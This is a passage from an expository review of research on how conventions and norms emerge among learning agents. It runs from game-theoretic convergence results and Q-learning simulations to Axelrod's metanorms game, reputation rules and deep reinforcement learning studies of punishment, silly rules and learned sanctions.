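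Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved a similar result for agents that forecast one another's actions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. If each agent makes calibrated forecasts of the other's play and chooses its best response to them, average play converges to the set of correlated equilibria. Foster and Vohra also proved that in almost every game, agents can reach any correlated equilibrium using some calibrated rule, so calibration alone doesn't determine which one they will reach.

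Regret matching requires an agent to know its own payoff table and observe what the others do. Hart and Mas-Colell removed both requirements in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Their modified rule uses only the agent's own past actions and payoffs, which makes it closer to reinforcement learning. If the long-run frequencies of play settle on a pattern, that pattern is again a correlated equilibrium.

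### Replicator dynamics

In replicator dynamics, strategies spread when they earn more than average. The model describes the population as a whole and leaves out individual histories. Sandholm (2007) explains in *Evolution and Learning in Games* that in the biological version, agents have fixed actions and natural selection changes how common each action is.

If x is the share of agents that hunt stag, the equation for our stag hunt becomes

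dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

The share of stag hunters grows if it starts above ¾ and shrinks if it starts below. A population with 80 per cent stag hunters ends up hunting only stag, and one with 70 per cent ends up hunting only hare. The equation assumes that agents never make mistakes, so either convention, once reached, lasts forever. Stochastic stability, by contrast, is about which convention survives repeated disturbances.

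Replicator dynamics need not produce a single shared norm. In the 2026 traffic-light model, Puelma Touzel found an intermediate setting in which many starting populations ended up as a lasting mixture of agents who went on red and stopped on green and agents who ignored the light and randomised.

### Limits of the proofs

Most of these examples have two players and two actions. Shoham and Tennenholtz hoped for general results about speed, but they doubted this was possible because the details of each game affected the outcome so strongly. The regret theorems cover any finite game, but they don't select a convention.

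Random pairing is another strong assumption. Shoham and Tennenholtz described their agents as "faceless masses" that cannot recognise one another, which rules out reputation and leadership. Young's framework allows agents to meet their neighbours more often, but it too assumes that a single agent usually has little influence. He notes that a respected person in a village may change a norm fairly quickly. Simulations have shown that the networks connecting agents also matter.

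A population may also never reach the outcome the proofs predict. One that starts out hunting stag might finish its work long before enough mistakes coincide to overturn that convention. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, studied agents who occasionally compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen alternative and switch if the gain exceeds a random switching cost. They constructed a game with three roles and only eight strategies in total, in which the time needed to get close to equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents in each role. A route to equilibrium always exists, but when the switching costs are independent, they average out in a large population, so the population rarely takes that route.

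Arieli and Young found that disturbances affecting many agents at once can solve this problem. For example, a communications failure might temporarily prevent everyone using one strategy from learning about another. Such failures slow individual agents down, but they can make the population converge much faster. With suitable shared disturbances, the time to get close to equilibrium has an upper limit that does not depend on the population's size.

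Small groups can settle on a convention much sooner than the worst cases suggest. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which six people repeatedly bargained with a programmed seller over 17 units, after seeing samples of the seller's recent demands. In 11 of 13 trials of one version, at least five of the six people came to demand the same amount for four rounds in a row. This took 33 rounds on average, and the amount they settled on ranged from 9 to 14 units. Young notes that the theory does not directly predict how long this takes in practice, because that depends on how often people depart from their best response.

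## Simulations with simple learners

The convergence proofs mostly cover populations in which any agent can meet any other and all agents learn in the same way. Researchers can drop either assumption in a simulation. In the simplest simulations, agents copy what they see others do, or keep a small table of how well each action has worked. These agents need little computing power, so researchers can simulate large groups of them many times.

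### Copying others and learning in private

Walker and Wooldridge (1995), in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared sixteen mechanisms by which agents might agree on a convention using only local information. In the simplest, each agent adopts the strategy it has seen most often. In others, agents also share their memories with agents of the same type, or recommend a strategy once it has worked well for them. The sixteen also included highest cumulative reward, the rule from the convergence proofs. Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka (2012), in *Manipulating convention emergence using influencer agents*, call the results tentative, but count the study among the earliest to show that local encounters can produce a convention across a whole society.

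Many early models let agents watch a large share of the encounters between others, as Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau point out in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*. This would be hard for a robot in a large building, for example. Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), therefore had agents learn only from their own encounters, with changing partners.

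A common way to do this is a simple form of Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth, and after trying a it updates the estimate to

(1 − α) × Q(a) + α × reward,

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a robot values keeping right at 2 and its α is 0.1. If it passes another robot safely and gets 4 points, the estimate rises to 2.2. If it collides and loses a point, the estimate falls to 1.7. The robot usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but now and then it picks one at random in case its estimates are out of date.

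In one of Sen and Airiau's test cases, two drivers meet at a crossing and one has to yield. Each agent learns separately what to do when the other car is on its left and when it is on its right. The population can settle on yielding to the left or to the right. Sen and Airiau also found that two populations that seldom meet can develop different norms.

### How long agreement takes

Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, measured how long 225 agents on a 15 by 15 grid took to agree on a side of the road. When two agents met, each gained 4 points if they chose the same side and lost 1 point if they chose different sides. Each agent had at least one encounter per iteration. The time to agree depended greatly on how the agents learned.

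| Learning rule | How the agent chooses | Iterations until a norm emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Usually takes the action with the higher estimated payoff | About 100 |
| WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast") | Shifts its probabilities gradually towards the better action, and faster when it is doing badly | About 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | Gives the best response to how often past partners chose each action | About 50,000 |

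In mixed populations, the quick learners helped the slow ones. Q-learners combined with either of the two slower types took about 500 iterations, while the two slower types together took about 2,000. The quick learners probably helped because they soon behaved consistently, which gave the slow ones a steady pattern to learn from.

Mukherjee and colleagues considered a norm to have emerged when the average payoff reached 3.5 out of a maximum of 4, which requires 90 per cent of encounters to match. Their Q-learners acted at random a tenth of the time, so even a population in complete agreement would average only about 3.5.

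Other researchers use different thresholds for convergence. According to *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022), Kittock required at least 90 per cent of agents to converge on the same action. Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir required 100 per cent in *Topology and memory effect on convention emergence* (2009), because they had seen populations switch to the other convention after 90 per cent had agreed. Convergence times from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the game is the same.

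Most of this work gives agents two options. Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) review earlier work in *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions* and report that agents typically take longer to converge when they have more options.

### A few agents that never change

When two conventions are equally good, learners settle on each about half the time, so a small influence can determine which one they adopt. Sen and Airiau found that four agents that always chose the same action were enough to get a population of 3,000 to adopt it.

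Mukherjee and colleagues tried smaller numbers of fixed agents in their grid. One did not speed up agreement, two or three did, and four sped it up further. They then placed two fixed agents far apart, one always driving on the right and the other always on the left. The learners agreed on a single side every time, although the researchers had expected each fixed agent to convert its neighbourhood. Each side won equally often. In one run, even an agent next to the losing fixed agent joined the majority, because its other three neighbours were learners too.

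Franks and colleagues doubted that four fixed agents in 3,000 would be enough in a realistic system, because Sen and Airiau's agents had only two options and no network restricting who met whom. They tested fixed agents in a population that had to agree on which words stand for which concepts, with ten billion possible vocabularies. A relatively small proportion of fixed agents could still steer the population towards a good vocabulary, but faulty or malicious agents could steer it towards a bad one in the same way.

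Overturning a convention is harder than tipping an undecided population. Marchant and colleagues let 1,000 Q-learners with ten options interact for 5,000 steps, long enough for a convention to settle. They then replaced 50 of its best-connected followers with agents that always chose a rival action. On a random network, the convention lost more followers than those 50, but its membership then levelled off. Marchant and colleagues think the inserted agents caused nearby agents to switch, while agents further away had learned the old convention too firmly to change. But they also found that a small proportion of agents could replace a convention if they were well placed and stayed long enough. Researchers have since tested committed minorities in populations of language models.

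### How networks speed up agreement or block it

Villatoro and colleagues varied which agents could meet, starting with agents arranged in a ring. When each agent could meet only its closest neighbours, news of a choice had to pass through many intermediaries, and agreement took a long time. Agreement came faster as the neighbourhoods widened, until each agent could meet about 30 per cent of the population. Beyond that point, extra contacts did little to shorten the chain of intermediaries between distant agents or speed up agreement.

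Their agents had an unusual reward, which depended on both partners' past choices. The game looks at the last few actions of the two agents together and finds the more common one. An agent that has just chosen this majority action receives

(number of times it chose the majority action) / (number of times both agents chose it).

A robot that chooses anything other than the majority action earns nothing. Suppose two robots each remember five actions, and one has kept right four times and the other twice. Keeping right is the majority action, with six choices out of ten. If both now keep right, the first earns 4/6 and the second 2/6. The robot that has conformed more earns more, which is meant to capture how societies judge individuals by their past. Agents with longer memories took longer to agree because each new choice changed their record less.

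In networks with hubs, which are agents with far more connections than the rest, rival conventions survived side by side indefinitely when both partners learned from every encounter. For example, suppose two connected hubs each have ten followers with no other connections, and one group keeps right while the other keeps left. In every step, each hub has at least ten encounters with its followers that confirm its habit. The two hubs meet much less often, and when they do, their combined records contain as many rights as lefts, so the game picks the majority action at random. To switch sides, a hub would have to lose several of these draws and try the other side at the right moments, without its followers reinforcing the old habit in between.

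If only the agent that starts an encounter learns from it, a hub learns just once per step, and the population is more likely to reach agreement. Villatoro and colleagues also tried multiplying an agent's reward by its partner's number of connections, which gave hubs more influence. This sped up agreement in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It could not remove rival conventions when all the hubs were equally well connected and both partners learned, because no hub had more influence than another.

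The grid gave the opposite result to the ring. Agents that met only their four nearest neighbours agreed faster than agents with dozens of possible partners, because they met each neighbour more often. This outweighed any delay from reconciling local norms, which Mukherjee and colleagues had also expected small neighbourhoods to produce. The advantage disappeared when the population contained three or four types of learner.

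The two studies differ in several ways, and it isn't clear which difference explains their disagreement. It is harder for a convention to spread around a ring than across a grid, because agents in a ring of 100 can be up to 50 neighbour-to-neighbour steps apart, while those on the 15 by 15 grid, whose opposite edges join up, are never more than 14 steps apart. The history-based reward probably also makes established local habits harder to change. Neither result supports a general rule that local contact helps or hinders the emergence of a convention.

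### Axelrod's norms game

Agents in a coordination game have nothing to gain by breaking a convention. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked whether agents would uphold a norm that each had an interest in breaking. He treated a norm as stronger the more regularly people follow it and the more often they punish those they catch breaking it.

*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) describes Axelrod's norms model in enough detail to rebuild it. Twenty agents take turns getting a chance to defect, for instance by staying too long at a shared charger.

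| Event | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | The defector gains 3, and each of the other 19 loses 1 |
| An agent punishes a defector | The defector loses 9, and the punisher loses 2 |
| An agent punishes someone for not punishing (metanorms game only) | The lenient agent loses 9, and the punisher loses 2 |

Each time an agent has a chance to defect, the simulation draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given agent will see the defection. An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness, each between 0 and 1 in steps of one seventh. The agent knows S and defects if its boldness is greater than S. If it sees another agent defect, it punishes that agent with a probability equal to its vengefulness.

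Suppose an agent with boldness 3/7 gets a chance to defect when S, the chance that any other agent sees it, is 0.3. It defects and gains 3 points. On average 5.7 of the others see it, and if their vengefulness is 2/7, about 1.6 of them punish it. The defector loses nearly 15 points to punishment, so bold agents do badly in this population.

The agents do not learn during their lifetimes. After four rounds, those that have scored at least one standard deviation above average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations then alter some of the copies. One can also read this process as agents imitating the strategies of those that have done well.

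Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that the norm would usually collapse, and Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. Boldness falls at first because bold agents lose points when vengeful agents punish them. But an agent also loses 2 points each time it punishes another, so agents that leave punishment to others score higher. Vengefulness then declines until defecting raises an agent's score again.

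### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish violators. If an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the other 18 notices this with the same probability S as before and may punish the lenient agent. Axelrod used the same vengefulness trait for both kinds of punishment. The norm against defection became established in all five of his runs. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

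Galan and Izquierdo also ran this game 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed as the runs went on.

Their analysis explains why. If boldness and vengefulness could take any value, the game would have two stable states. In one, everyone is bold and nobody punishes. In the other, everyone always punishes and boldness is 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. This fraction follows from the payoffs because evolution favours agents that score higher relative to others, whatever their absolute scores. A defector gains 3 while each rival loses 1, which puts it 4 points ahead. If 19 vengeful agents each see it with probability S, it can expect to lose 171 × S, while each rival can expect to lose 2 × S by punishing it. Defecting therefore leaves an agent ahead only if S is less than 4/169.

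This cooperative state is vulnerable because defections become so rare and well hidden that leniency is safe. If S is 1 per cent, an agent that ignores a defection can expect to lose 18 × 0.01 × 9, or about 1.6 points, which is less than the 2 points it would lose by punishing. When nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's payoff and can drift downwards by chance. By the time a bold mutant appears, there may be too few vengeful agents left to stop it.

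The outcome was also sensitive to several choices that Axelrod had made without strong reasons.

| Change to the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutations a tenth as frequent | It collapsed much sooner and recovered less often |
| Cost and severity of punishing the lenient both cut to a tenth | It collapsed quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | It held in almost every run |
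| Agents reproduce by winning random two-way contests | It collapsed quickly and almost always |

Raising the temptation to defect saved the norm because, when defecting pays more, agents defect in riskier situations where others are more likely to see them. Lenient agents then get caught more often, so vengefulness stays high. Frequent mutations help in a similar way, by producing new defectors before vengefulness has drifted far.

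The smaller penalty for leniency is the most damaging of these changes, because the original penalty was so extreme. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo cite the observation that people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but seldom at those who don't complain about it.

Galan and Izquierdo defend studying the very long run, even though no real group lasts a million generations. They argue that nothing in the model fixes how long a generation is, and that the question was whether metanorms can sustain a norm or merely delay its collapse. Axelrod's condition about favourable starting points also fails in the long run. Mutations can eventually carry the population from any state to any other, so the share of time it spends in each does not depend on where it began. *Axelrod's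 metanorms models* notes that this would change without mutation, because a population in which everyone had the same strategy could then never leave it.

Galán and Izquierdo did not intend their work as a criticism of Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for such runs in 1986. *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks* (Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi, 2011) extended the game to agents with limited connections.

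Much of the norm was built into the model. Agents can punish only defectors and those who tolerate them, so the population never has to work out which behaviour to punish. Because vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment, no agent can punish defectors to avoid being punished itself while leaving others to punish those who tolerate defection. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without this link.

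### Reputation as a norm about judging others

Agents can also discourage selfishness by refusing to help those who have behaved badly, which saves them the effort of helping. Suppose one robot can use 1 unit of energy to save another robot 3 units. The two are unlikely to meet again, so the helper can't expect a favour in return, but other robots may help it later because they know it has helped. This is called indirect reciprocity.

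Cooperation based on reputation requires a norm for judging others. Under the obvious rule, robots that help are good and robots that refuse are bad. A robot that refuses to help a known free-rider therefore gets a bad reputation itself, and others will then refuse to help it.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How Should We Define Goodness?*, searched for better rules. In their model, everyone has a public standing, either good or bad. A judgement of a donor can depend on the donor's standing, the recipient's standing and whether the donor helped. This makes eight cases with two possible verdicts each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways of judging. A donor's decision to help can depend on both parties' standing, which gives 16 ways of acting and 4,096 combinations of judging and acting. Only eight combinations, now known as the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and resisted invasion by other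 ways of acting when agents occasionally made mistakes. The table shows what standing a donor earns under these rules.

| Donor's standing | Recipient's standing | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Either | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Either | Either |

Each of the three cells marked "either" can go two ways, which gives the eight rules. Under all eight, good agents help good agents and refuse bad ones. A good agent keeps its standing when it refuses a bad one, and a bad agent can regain good standing by helping a good one.

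The leading eight depend on everyone agreeing about who is good. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), agents form their own opinions and sometimes misperceive what others did. If one robot wrongly believes that a second is bad and refuses to help it, a third robot that thinks the second is good sees an unjustified refusal and thinks badly of the first. Disagreements can spread this way, and most of the leading eight were no longer stable under these conditions.

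Ohtsuki and Iwasa worked out which rules would last, but not how agents could come to share one. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) studied this question with Q-learners in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. They found that agents face two coordination problems when they use reputation. The agents have to agree on how to treat someone with a given label, since learners don't start out knowing that "good" means they should help. They also have to agree on which behaviour earns which label. Both problems have several equilibria, including ones with little cooperation, and the learners often ended up in those.

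Two additions together made cooperation stable, even when agents were learning to assign reputations and to use them at the same time. The researchers seeded the population with fixed agents that already followed a cooperative strategy, much like Sen and Airiau's four. They also gave each learner extra reward in proportion to how well its strategy would do against itself. In the energy example, if two robots each get a chance to help the other, a strategy of helping earns 2 against itself and one of refusing earns nothing, so the bonus favours helping. However, the bonus in effect rewards a learner according to how it would fare if everyone behaved as it does, which is close to building in a moral principle. Without such help, ordinary reward learning was a poor way to find the rules that theorists recommend.

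Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, divided a population of agents into two groups and let judgements depend on group membership. Depending on the norm, agents cooperated fairly or favoured one group. Fewer norms led to fair cooperation among reinforcement learners than equilibrium analysis had suggested. When the majority group defected, the minority came to defect as well, but not the other way round.

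### What the simple models leave out

These models are useful because a researcher can change one part and leave everything else alone. Villatoro and colleagues traced rival conventions to whether one partner or both learned from a meeting, which would be very hard to establish in a human community. Galan and Izquierdo showed that changing how agents reproduce was enough to reverse Axelrod's result. Because a single change can reverse a result, it is risky to draw conclusions from one version of a model, especially about norms that go against self-interest. The finding that learners settle on one of two equally good conventions has held up under many learning rules, as long as the network does not divide the learners into separate groups.

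The coordination studies are also evidence about conventions in a fairly thin sense. A Q-learner that keeps right will change sides if enough others do, so its behavior isn't a mere habit in the sense of the corridor example. But it doesn't represent what others ought to do, and no agent reacts to a breach except by colliding.

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) criticises earlier work for ignoring whether the resulting norms are fair and for keeping the same agents throughout. On Wikipedia, by contrast, users come and go but build on one another's work. The robots in Shoham and Tennenholtz's planned building would also have come and gone, and each newcomer would have started with an empty table of payoffs.

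The largest omission in these simulations is perception. In Axelrod's game, an agent that sees a defection immediately recognizes it, and "punish" is a ready-made action with a fixed effect. A robot in a warehouse would see only another robot standing at a charger. It would have to learn from its camera images that the other robot had stayed too long, that this was bad for the others, and how to make it leave.

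## Deep reinforcement learning with agents that punish

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of payoffs. At each step, the network receives an image of the agent's surroundings and chooses a basic move, such as turning left or stepping forward. A table would need a separate entry for every possible image, but a network can learn to respond in similar ways to similar images.

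Researchers can put agents in small worlds that resemble video games, where cooperating and punishing each take a series of actions. To punish another agent, an agent has to chase it and take aim. The chase takes time that the punisher could have spent earning reward, and the punisher may hit the wrong agent. The agents also have to learn in a certain order, because none can learn that breaking a rule leads to punishment until others have learned to punish.

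### Conventions among agents with different tastes

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied whether such agents can settle on a convention when they prefer different ones. They put 24 agents in a field with berries of five colours. An agent gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. It can also replant an unripe berry in any colour, which turns the agent that colour. Berries ripen much faster when more of them share a colour, so every agent would eat more if the whole field were one colour.

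Two problems discourage agents from planting red. Early on, an agent that stops eating to plant red may be wasting its time because too few others are doing the same, which is the start-up problem. Once red is common, each agent would rather eat and leave the planting to others, which is the free-rider problem. The researchers separated the two by varying the agents' tastes and the state of the field at the start of each episode.

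| Field at the start | Tastes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Agents earned the most reward possible |
| All yellow | Four equal groups with different favourites | Agents soon learned to leave the field yellow, and ate as much as possible |
| Five colours equally common | All prefer yellow | Agents planted until about 58 per cent of the berries were yellow, then left the rest to others |
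| Five colours equally common | Four equal groups with different favourites | No colour became dominant, agents fought more and they ate the least |

The third row shows free-riding alone, since these agents had nothing to disagree about. The fourth row adds the start-up problem. An existing convention was also hard to change. Even when all 24 agents preferred red, they made no strong effort to replant an all-yellow field.

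A large group with the same taste sometimes overcame the start-up problem. In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups. If every agent had planted only its favourite, about 46 per cent of the berries would have been red. At first, each group planted its own colour. Later the agents that preferred blue began to plant red, followed by those that preferred yellow. Köster and colleagues measure a convention by the gap between what agents plant and what their tastes alone would predict.

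These agents are "model-free": they learn which moves have brought reward without learning to predict the consequences of each move, and they never reason about one another's plans. The researchers compare them to two rowers who find a common rhythm by trial and error and would have to find a new one if the wind changed. Their conventions therefore lack the common knowledge that Lewis required, although each agent's choice depends on what the others have been doing.

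The researchers built in the tastes, the ripening rule and the colour change that reveals what an agent last planted. They also gave the agents a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game, but attached no rule or reward to using it. The agents chose which colour to plant. However, the measure counts berries, not reactions to agents that plant the wrong colour, so it can't show whether planting red had become a norm.

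### What silly rules reveal about a group

Agents that rely on one another to punish rule-breakers need to know how reliably the others will do it. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argued in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that apparently pointless rules can help agents find this out. In their terms, a rule is important if one agent's obedience directly benefits another, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, although the people who follow a silly rule may care about it deeply.

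Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. One man makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it. The mockery indicates that the arrow-making customs are rules and not just habits.

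Suppose a village depends on its members to confront thieves. Theft is rare, so a villager seldom learns whether the neighbours would step in. If the neighbours also scold anyone who wears the wrong hat, the villager can see every day, at little risk, whether they are willing to enforce rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this legibility.

They tested the idea in simulated groups of 100 agents. Each agent either always punishes violations or never does. In each interaction, one agent is the potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 point otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's score doesn't change in either case. Punishers lose a small amount from their score in every interaction for signaling that they are punishers. Ignoring that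 loss, belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers.

The agents don't know the true share of punishers, so they estimate it from the punishers and non-punishers they have met, and they leave for good if membership no longer seems worthwhile. An agent that starts as if it had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates the share at 0.6. Meeting one non-punisher lowers this only to 30/51, or about 0.59. An agent that starts with counts of 1.2 and 0.8 has the same initial estimate, but meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4. A few unlucky meetings could make this agent leave a group that was worth staying in.

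Silly rules give such an agent more evidence before it has much to lose. In the simulations, silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones, so if 90 per cent of interactions concern silly rules, an agent has ten interactions in the time it would otherwise have one.

| Share of punishers | Agents' initial confidence in their estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | High | They bring only costs, and groups shrink or collapse more often as the cost of showing one's type rises |
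| 60 per cent | Low | More groups survive, if showing one's type is cheap |
| 40 per cent | Low | Groups collapse sooner, which is better for their members |

In the second case, about 75 per cent of the groups in which 90 per cent of interactions were silly survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Silly rules are therefore useful in this model only when agents are unsure about enforcement and the rules take few resources to maintain.

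The researchers built in all the rules and decided which agents would punish. The agents chose only whether to stay, so the simulation can't show whether silly rules would help agents learn to punish.

### A world with a slow poison

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied that question in a foraging world in their 2022 paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents at a time move around a grid of 33 by 12 squares, and each sees only the area near it. They eat berries of 24 colours, which are so plentiful that the agents hardly compete for them. Each berry is normally worth 4 points, including the poisonous pink ones. Starting a hundred steps after an agent eats a pink berry, each berry it eats is worth only 1 point.

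By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten many other berries and perhaps met several other agents, so it cannot easily tell which event reduced its reward. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem.

Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. In some conditions, an agent that eats a forbidden berry is "marked" by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. The mark disappears once another agent punishes the marked agent.

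| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Punishing a marked agent earns nearly as much as eating four berries, so it is worthwhile if the chase is short. The agent that ate the pink berry may now lose 35 points within a few steps, instead of suffering a weaker loss after a hundred. Even accurate punishment reduces the group's total points, so a rule has to prevent enough poisoning to make up for this.

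The study compared three conditions: no forbidden berries, an important rule against the pink berry, and the same rule plus a silly rule against one harmless berry. It trained five populations without rules and 15 populations under each of the other two conditions. Each population had 12 agents.

### The benefit of a second, pointless taboo

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of rules, they soon spent less time poisoned. After an initial learning period, they also earned more in total than the populations without rules, even counting what they lost through punishment.

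The populations with the silly rule also earned higher total rewards for a while than those with only the important rule, although they had an extra violation to punish that harmed nobody. The researchers divided training into ten equal periods and found significant differences in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for testing ten periods (uncorrected p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003). The advantage did not last to the end of training.

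At first, the agents with two forbidden berries ate more of them than the agents with only one. Later they ate fewer in total, and they spent less time poisoned.

In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), some populations with only the important rule went back to punishing unmarked agents after they had learned not to, whereas those with the silly rule did not. The researchers also varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the poison's delay. The silly rule tended to help more in crowded worlds and when the cause of the poisoning was harder to identify, but the benefit did not increase steadily in any of these tests. For instance, it was largest with eight agents and smaller with nine or ten.

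### Enforcement as a skill that carries over

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to a difference between enforcing rules and obeying them. An agent chases and hits a marked target in the same way whichever berry the target ate, so practice with one rule improves its enforcement of every rule. But to obey the rules, an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. A silly rule gives agents more violations to practise punishing early in training. As enforcement becomes faster and more reliable, agents can more easily connect eating a pink berry with the loss that follows.

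Here, silly rules give agents practice at punishing, whereas in the earlier simulations of the legibility argument, they gave agents information about whether others would punish.

The order in which the skills developed fits this explanation. The agents first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid forbidden berries. Among the populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which is not statistically significant with 15 populations.

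These correlations come from groups in which every agent affects the others, so the researchers also tested agents individually. They took copies of each agent from different points in training, turned off learning, and placed each copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. They measured how long the copy took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent, up to a limit of 30 steps. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and slower to eat the poisonous berry. Early punishing was again associated with later avoidance, with correlations of −0.86 for the important rule alone and −0.46 when the silly rule was added. The second correlation was again not statistically significant.

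The evidence that the silly rule helped is therefore stronger than the evidence about why. The researchers added or removed the rule, so its effect on rewards is causal. But they did not vary practice separately from the rule, which they could do by giving some agents extra marked targets to chase without adding a second forbidden berry. Research on people has begun to examine a similar kind of transfer. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* looks at whether watching others punish some violations teaches people general rules of enforcement that they apply to new ones.

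When tested individually, the agents avoided forbidden berries even though no other agent was there to punish them. This looks more like a habit instilled by punishment than like the conditional preference that Bicchieri says underlies a norm. However, the agents had always trained alongside seven others, so they had never had a chance to learn that being alone was safe.

The researchers chose the forbidden berries, the simulation applied the marks automatically, and a bonus of 35 points made it profitable to punish marked agents. Köster and colleagues call this reward "hefty" and say they did not model how the rules emerge. They compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official announced the laws but ordinary citizens had to enforce them. The agents themselves learned to see, chase, punish and obey. The study therefore supports a claim about how groups learn to enforce rules,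 but leaves open where the rules or the wish to enforce them come from. The researchers mention a metanorm like the one in Axelrod's game as one possible source.

### Learning what the group will punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the fixed list of forbidden actions. In their model, an action counts as a violation only if the group tends to punish it. They assume all punishment is public. When one agent has another within range of its beam, everyone later learns what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. They imagine something similar for self-driving cars, which could record every honk in a shared database.

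Each agent has two separate neural networks. One is a classifier, which looks at an image of another agent and estimates the probability p that a member of the group would punish it. Training reduces its prediction error,

−z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p),

where z is 1 if the potential punisher fired and 0 if it did not. If the classifier predicts punishment with a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1 when punishment follows and 2.3 when it does not. It therefore learns to avoid confident mistakes.

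The other network chooses the agent's actions, using the agent's current view and the classifier's prediction. Besides its reward from the world, the agent gets a bonus or penalty for how it uses the beam.

| What the agent does | The classifier predicts punishment (p ≥ 0.5) | The classifier predicts no punishment (p < 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | +α | −β |
| Does not fire | 0 | 0 |

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so an agent lost more by punishing against the group's pattern than it gained by punishing in line with it. It lost nothing by failing to punish. The agents had no built-in motivation to obey, but obeying helped them avoid punishment. One hit froze the target for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps took away 10 points and temporarily removed the target.

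The researchers tested these agents in two worlds:

- **Allelopathic Harvest** is a version of the berry field with three colours and 16 agents. Half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from others, and half get twice as much from green. Nobody prefers blue.
- **Clean Up with Startup Problem** has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow only if the agents clean up much more of one kind than of the other, so they have to agree on which to clean and then get enough agents to do it. It is a variant of the Cleanup world from the experiments on contracts.

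In both worlds, agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted or the pollution they last cleaned. In the berry field, an agent that has been eating instead of planting usually turns grey, so free-riders are easy to spot.

The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm but got no bonus for punishing like the group. Over 20 runs in the berry field and 10 in the other world, the agents with the bonus coordinated better and earned more total reward. In the berry field, the most common colour made up more than half of the berries on average. The reward totals include losses from punishment but leave out the bonus.

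They also achieved this without punishing less. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry field and rose in the other world, but the targets changed. In the berry field, Vinitsky and colleagues found that an agent was more likely to be hit while it was grey, or had the second most common colour, than while it had the dominant colour. This gave agents a reason to plant, and to plant the dominant colour.

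### How groups settle on different norms

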